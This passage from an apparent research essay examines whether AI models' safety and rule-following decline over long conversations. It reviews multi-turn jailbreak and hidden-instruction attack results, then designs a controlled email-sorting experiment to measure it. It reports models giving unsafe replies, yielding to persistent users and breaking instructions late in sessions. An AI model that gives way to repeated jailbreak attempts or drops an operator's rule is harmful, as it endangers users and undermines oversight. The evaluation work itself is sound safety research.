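Finally, a longer conversation gives a persistent user more chances to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI plots its multi-turn jailbreak results against the number of attempts, and counts a model as successful only if it resists all of them. That score can only fall or stay level as attempts increase, even if the model doesn't become less resistant. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used a similar measure for malicious instructions hidden in documents and websites. The estimated chance of at least one successful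 attack in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful for judging risk, but they don't show that safeguards weaken over a long conversation, because an attacker could make each attempt in a separate one.

Counting a conversation as unsafe if it contains any unsafe reply raises the measured rate within three turns. In *TAF-MED*, at most 63.0% of replies were unsafe at any single turn, but 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. A later safe reply may come too late for someone who acts on the dangerous one, so the higher figure is the right one for estimating harm.

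### What developers' tests compare

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol "including across longer trajectories". Its jailbreak test supports the claim of greater robustness, especially as the attackers were quite different from those used in training. But the results are arranged by attempts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation.

OpenAI's other main multi-turn test simulates extended conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The simulated users are realistic but adversarial, and react to what the model writes. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

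Scoring every message is better than scoring only the last one, but a single average doesn't show whether safety declines during a conversation. If 98% of replies are safe in the first half of a conversation and 82% in the second, the average is 90%, the same as for a model that stays at 90% throughout. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by calculating a separate average for each turn, and it must already have the labels to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, again lists both the jailbreak test and the simulated conversations.

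Anthropic also compares models with each other in its summaries of multi-turn tests. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, and that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better in both single-turn and multi-turn tests when given the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt. It also found that Claude Opus 5 performed in line with Opus 4.8, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should be when the aim is to reduce harm. These comparisons don't show whether a model is as safe at turn 30 as at turn 1, because two models can score equally whether both stay steady or both decline.

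Anthropic reports Opus 5's low rate of refusing harmless requests alongside its single-turn results. An earlier Anthropic system card also lists benign requests under single-turn evaluations and puts multi-turn testing under a separate heading. The rate at which a model refuses harmless first messages can't show whether its threshold for refusing has changed thirty turns later.

Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. This could also change later turns, because a user who has to explain the purpose at turn 2 may drop the request or give the model better information for judging the next one.

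Which model looks safer can depend on the turn at which researchers compare them. In *TAF-MED*, 25.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first replies were unsafe, compared with 33.8% of GPT-5.4 Mini's. But among conversations that began safely, 96.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

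## How to design a test that could settle the question

Suppose a company has an agent sort its incoming emails. The agent forwards repair requests to an outside firm and holds everything else, but it must never forward an email that contains a customer's bank details, even if the email asks for a repair. The manager suspects that the agent breaks this rule more often late in a long run. An experiment that tests compliance with the rule could show whether the agent really gets worse, and why.

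The task is deliberately simple. The agent can sort each email without remembering any other, and it answers only "forward" or "hold". If it explained its decisions, it would keep restating the rule, so the rule would never be far back in the text.

The choice of rule also affects what the test measures. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave 12 models eight formatting rules early in a simulated debugging session, then asked for the same incident report at a turn between 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Gamage thinks that bans become less effective as text accumulates, but notes that the incident number appeared in the model's earlier replies, where it could serve as an example. A ban leaves no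 such examples, so it is a better test of whether a model still follows an instruction it read long ago.

### The quantity to measure

The probe is an email that asks for a repair and has an account number somewhere in a quoted older message. The agent passes if it holds the email. The researchers want to know

effect of turns = P(pass | 200 turns, all else equal) − P(pass | 10 turns, all else equal)

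A value of −0.05 would mean that the extra turns lower the pass rate by five percentage points. The probe is identical in both cases, so the pass rate can't fall merely because late requests are harder. Failures also can't accumulate over the run, because the researchers score one probe at a time.

Before looking for causes, researchers should check whether performance declines. They can have an agent sort 200 emails, one per turn, and test it at turns chosen at random before the run starts. If it passes as often near turn 200 as near turn 10, there is little to explain. If it passes less often near turn 200, they can vary one factor at a time to find the cause.

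### The same emails in more turns

It is hard to add turns without adding text, but here the researchers can repackage the same 200 emails. One version presents 20 emails per message over 10 turns, another presents four per message over 50 turns, and another presents one per message over 200 turns. The agent reads the same words and makes the same number of decisions each time. (Each turn adds a few formatting tokens, which the researchers can offset by trimming email signatures.)

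To change the amount of text, they use either short emails of about 100 tokens or the same emails with long signatures and old threads attached, at about 500 tokens. To change the distance, they move the rule, always putting it at the start of a user's message. The full set of factors is:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Turns | 10, 50 or 200 |
| Total tokens | 20,000 or 100,000 |
| Tokens between the rule and the probe | 10,000, 20,000 or 100,000 |
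| Instructions in force | 1 or 10 |
| Source of the earlier replies | the agent's own, neutral, checked, or another model's |

Neutral replies say only "received". Checked replies are the agent's own replies with every mistake corrected. Gamage says the way to separate the effect of accumulated text from the effect of earlier violations is to run a test with a perfect earlier history, and checked replies would provide that history.

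Past mistakes can affect the agent only if it has had chances to break the rule, so four of the last 20 emails in the history contain bank details. An agent that handles each one correctly 90% of the time will mishandle at least one in about a third of its runs. These emails come late so that the agent always has the rule before it sees them. Without the rule, it would be right to forward them, and it might later copy its own example.

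Crossing all the factors gives 144 combinations, but 24 are impossible because a rule can't be 100,000 tokens back in a 20,000-token conversation. The researchers should leave these out and compare the longest distance with the shorter ones only in conversations long enough to include it. A regression would produce estimates for the missing combinations, but only by extrapolating from the others.

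Some factors can't be separated. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), a study of how well models keep to a brief over several turns, compared conversations with a single request. It reports that controlling this comparison for tokens was uninformative, because a single request involves only one call to the model and its token count depends on that. This is a good reason to start at 10 turns instead of one.

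Researchers also can't control how many mistakes an agent makes in its own history. If the agent makes more mistakes in the 200-turn version than in the 10-turn version, the additional mistakes are part of the effect of the extra turns. Comparing the results with those from checked histories shows how much of the effect is due to mistakes.

Earlier attempts to separate these factors show why the repackaging is useful. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) describes a test that puts the same yes-or-no question at the end of conversations of 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 turns, but the conversations with more turns also contain more text.

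*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as tracking account balances. The models received the same instructions one per turn, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in one message. As the number of steps grew, success fell fastest with the shortened history, and Mittal concluded that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline. But as Mittal acknowledges, shortening the history also removed the agent's earlier reasoning, which may be why it did worse. Repackaged emails avoid this problem because every version contains the same information.

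*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that an agent's odds of following an instruction fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function it wrote, though the decline wasn't steady. The number of functions predicted the decline better than the number of turns or the time taken. If the number of decisions drives the decline, presenting the same 200 emails in different ways won't reveal it, because the number of decisions stays the same. The researchers would need extra runs with 20 emails of 1,000 tokens each, to compare with 200 emails of 100 tokens each at the same total length.

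### Probing a copy of the run

When the agent reaches the chosen turn, the software copies the whole context and adds the probe to the copy. It records the answer and deletes the copy. The original run continues without the probe, so earlier probes can't remind the agent of the rule. Researchers can make ten copies at the same point and give each a different probe.

Before the run begins, experimenters should randomly choose the turn at which they will intervene. If they waited until the agent looked confused, regression to the mean would make almost any intervention seem to help.

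If an agent edits files or moves money, the researchers also have to copy the files and accounts. *When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test whether an agent does better when the software keeps, shortens or removes the record of an earlier failure. It compared the versions from matching environment states and with matching random seeds.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing version of this test in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long coding sessions from volunteers, copied them at different points, and asked the copies questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" In a new chat, models usually give a careful answer about not having preferences. After a coding session, many just named a language. For comparison, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler with the same number of characters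 and turns.

In one session tested with 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler, on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely the answer kept to the usual assistant style. But the change did not build up over time. Across all 57 sessions, it was present at the first of ten checkpoints and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so models seem to respond to real work in general, not to the length or history of a particular session. In a later extension, the change was large for Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points) and close to zero for GPT-6.

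This is good evidence against gradual degradation in one kind of behaviour, but favouring Python is very different from breaking a rule, and many people wouldn't mind it. The 23 models also continued a session that Claude had produced, so the result doesn't show how most of them respond to their own work. The email experiment would use the same copying method, but it would test a rule with a clear right answer and include the agent's own replies as one of the histories.

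### The same probe in a fresh session

The researchers also give each probe to the model in a new session that contains the instructions in force and nothing else from the run. The emails are self-contained, so the model has all the information it needs. If the agent passes 80% of probes at turn 200 and 90% of the same probes in fresh sessions, something in the history is lowering its performance. If it passes 80% in both, the probes or the instructions are hard.

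Recovery in a fresh session doesn't show which part of the history was responsible, because a fresh session removes all of it at once. Mackworth's half-hour rest break left a similar doubt about his observers. To check whether time alone affects the model, researchers can leave some copies untouched for an hour before sending the probe. If the pass rate changes, they should suspect the software or an unannounced change of model.

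Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested several degrees of fresh start. A simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer to a factual question and then withdrew the claim. The experiment covered seven open models and two sets of 500 questions, which made 14 combinations of model and question set. A model counted as recovered if it met five conditions, one of which was that its accuracy was no more than one point below its accuracy without pressure.

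When the history stayed in place and the user only took back the claim or told the model to ignore it, models recovered in two or three of the 14 combinations, depending on the method. They recovered in all 14 when the experimenter deleted the pressure, but this was almost guaranteed because their input was then nearly the same as in the comparison without pressure. The intermediate versions are more informative. Models recovered in 11 combinations after a neutral summary and in 12 after a rebuilt statement of the facts, so they could often recover without a completely clean start.

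If a probe depended on earlier events, the fresh session would need a summary, which might leave out something important or organise the facts better than the original conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), which measures how earlier messages affect a model's answers, also points out that a different answer isn't automatically better. Sorting emails avoids both problems because the correct answer to the probe is the same with or without the history.

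### Keeping other differences out

Each run gets the emails in a new random order, except that the last 20 always include the four with bank details. The researchers use the same set of orders in every condition, so an unlucky order affects all the conditions equally. Arike and colleagues did something similar when they showed every trading agent the same messages for a given random seed.

Every probe also needs a harmless counterpart that the agent should forward, such as the same email with an order number in place of the account number. As in vigilance studies, researchers need both error rates, for probes forwarded and counterparts held, to tell a loss of ability from a greater willingness to forward. The counterparts must be hard enough that the agent holds some by mistake. For human studies, Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest raising the number of false alarms by changing the instructions,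 the rewards or the share of targets. Researchers could do the same in a small pilot with models.

A pilot also helps avoid models that can't show a decline. In Gamage's experiment, GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every run at every depth, so its score had no room to fall. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke one, which may mean it is very reliable or that the rules were too easy. For the email test, a pass rate of around 90% at turn 10 would leave room for change in both directions.

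These differences between models are a reason to report each model's results separately. If one model loses 20 points and three lose nothing, the average is a five-point loss, which none of the models had.

Whenever the researchers edit a history, they should also rerun the unedited version from the same point, since some answers change by chance. They should also alternate the conditions throughout the day and week. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that performance varies regularly over both periods, so a team that ran all its short conversations in the morning and all its long ones at night could mistake an effect of the time of day for an effect of length.

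A simple program can score one-word answers, but it must be designed with care. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's reply, and one model's measured accuracy on maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the replies are longer and need a judge, the judge should receive only the probe and the reply, with no indication of which turn they came from. Ding and colleagues did this, but scores from judges in five model families differed on whether the average change was positive or negative. All five judges' scores showed the same models changing more, so the rankings were more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

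Finally, the researchers should publish their choice of main comparison before collecting data. The design allows 40 separate comparisons between 10 and 200 turns, one for each combination of the other factors. If turns had no effect, about two of the 40 would still be statistically significant at the 5% level. A sensible main comparison would be the change in pass rate from 10 to 200 turns, with 100,000 tokens, one instruction at the start and the agent's own replies.

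If a plan has to change, the best a team can do is make the change public. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a planned study of self-modifying agents. Its conditions include cleared memory and inert filler. The plan fixes the measures and the decision rule before the first call to a model, and a public log records a reduction from four models to three.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, the researchers need the following number of independent probes in each condition:

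n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the rate falls from p₁ = 0.90 to p₂ = 0.85, n is about 680 runs at each depth. Gamage had 30 runs for most combinations of model, depth and condition. With 30 runs at each of two depths, the rate would have to fall from 90% to about 60% for a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Ten probes from the same run aren't independent, because they share a history. If one agent has made a bad mistake at turn 185, all ten of its copies will contain it. The number of probes therefore has to grow by a factor of

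1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of probes per run and ρ is the correlation between results from the same run. With ten probes and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each condition needs about 1,900 probes from 190 runs. Extra probes per run help less and less. Even with a thousand probes each, the researchers would still need about 137 runs.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, so the pilot should estimate the actual value. The probes must also differ, since 1,900 answers to a single email would show only how the agent handles that email. Researchers can calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs, as Li and colleagues did with their edited conversations. Treating all the probes as independent would make the confidence intervals about 40% too narrow.

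Collecting 190 runs for each of the 120 possible combinations would take 22,800 runs per model. Measuring the average effect of turns takes far fewer, because the researchers can pool the 40 combinations at each number of turns and do about five runs of each, for a total of 600. This works well if extra turns do about the same harm in every combination. Testing whether they do more harm when the rule is far away would take roughly four times as many runs for an effect of the same size.

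### Showing that performance did not decline

A test that finds no significant decline may have been too small to detect one. Gamage reports that the amount of text predicted failures but the turn number did not (p = 0.78). This doesn't show that turns are harmless, especially since later turns also came with more text, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

To claim that there is no meaningful decline, the researchers have to say in advance what size of change would matter. If they choose five percentage points, they then run an equivalence test, which succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. If the interval runs from −8 to +2, the result is inconclusive.

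Few people who claim equivalence state a margin in advance. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none had stated one. Singh also found that two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points on average, yet 17.7% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. The email researchers should therefore also report how many probes changed in each direction.

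When the true change is zero and the pass rate p is 90%, an equivalence test with margin *m* needs about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ *m*²

independent probes in each condition for an 80% chance of success. That is about 620 for a margin of five points and 3,850 for a margin of two. With ten probes per run, as before, the totals rise to about 1,700 and 10,800. (Singh's formula has 0.84 in place of 1.282, which gives only a 60% chance of success when there is truly no difference, because the result has to pass two tests.)

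If there is a small real decline, researchers need more data to show that it is smaller than the margin. With a true decline of two points and a margin of five, they would need about 1,340 independent probes instead of 620. *Do I Even Need a Multilevel Model?* (2026), which works through the same problem for grouped data in psychology, warns that the sample may need to be much larger still when the true value is very close to the margin.

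A margin is much less convincing when it is chosen after seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would have satisfied, but treats these only as limits on how big an effect could be. One replication ruled out only effects of at least 0.43 standard deviations, too wide a limit to count as a null result. Ding and colleagues set a margin of 0.08 points before testing whether compaction changes a model's answers. Across 169 compactions the average change was −0.03, so they could reasonably say that compaction made no meaningful difference on that measure.

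### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the pass rate should change if only one explanation is correct. The columns for more turns, more text and more instructions each compare two conditions that differ only in that factor. The last three columns show whether a change to a long run should bring the pass rate back up.

| Cause of the decline | More turns | More text | More instructions | Rule moved closer | Mistakes corrected | Fresh session |
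|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same | Recovers |
| Amount of text | Same | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Recovers |
| Distance from the rule | Same | Same | Same | Recovers | Same | Recovers |
| Number of instructions | Same | Same | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| The agent's earlier mistakes | Same or falls | Same or falls | Same or falls | Same | Recovers | Recovers |
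| Harder late requests, selection or counting | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

In the last row, a company's logs would show a decline that disappears once every condition gets the same probes.

To check for literal wear, the researchers can also send some probes to the live session at the end of a run, when the probes can no longer affect the run, and compare the answers with those from the copies.

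The results will probably be less tidy than the table. More text might do harm only when the rule is far away, or the agent's mistakes might explain half of the decline and distance from the rule the other half. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with neutral ones or another model's can help explain such results. If correcting the mistakes doesn't reduce the decline but using neutral replies does, the agent may be copying the pattern of its earlier answers even when they are right. If another model's mistakes do as much harm as the agent's own, the harm doesn't depend on who made them.

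If only the fresh session helps, something in the emails themselves might be responsible, since every long run contains the same 200. The researchers could repeat the test with another company's emails before concluding anything about long runs in general.

### From sorted emails to real work

A test this controlled is unrealistic, because real agents plan, explain themselves and use tools, and real users react to what they do. An agent that sorts 200 emails perfectly could still lose track of a rule while rebuilding a website, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with other kinds of work. They should also run a version with the product's normal software, including its summaries and reminders, because these affect what users experience.

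Logs of real use show what happens outside the experiment. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines people's conversations with a personal reflection agent that was supposed to keep its replies short. Early in a session, 82% of replies were within the limit, compared with 62% after the fifteenth turn. But the logs can't show that the agent became worse at following the limit, since the longer conversations may have been about more complicated subjects.

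If long runs in a log contain more errors, the errors may have made them long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated errors can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The email experiment avoids this problem by fixing the number of emails in advance.

Very long conversations may also be too rare in public data. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of conversations in WildChat and more than 90% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections, are shorter than 1,000 tokens. Companies have far more data and could use it to choose realistic lengths for the experiment. If hardly anyone reaches turn 200, the result at turn 50 matters more.

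Researchers can also experiment on the logs. *DelusionEval* (2026) replays real conversations linked to delusions and varies how many earlier messages the model sees before it replies. Its analysis of context includes a case only if the conversation had that many earlier messages, so short conversations aren't counted as long ones. It also accounts for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, which helps separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content.

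With users' consent, a company could also draw a random sample of live conversations, copy each at a random turn, and send the same probe to the copy and to a fresh session. The users' own conversations would not be affected. The histories would be as realistic as possible, but the company could not control what they contained.
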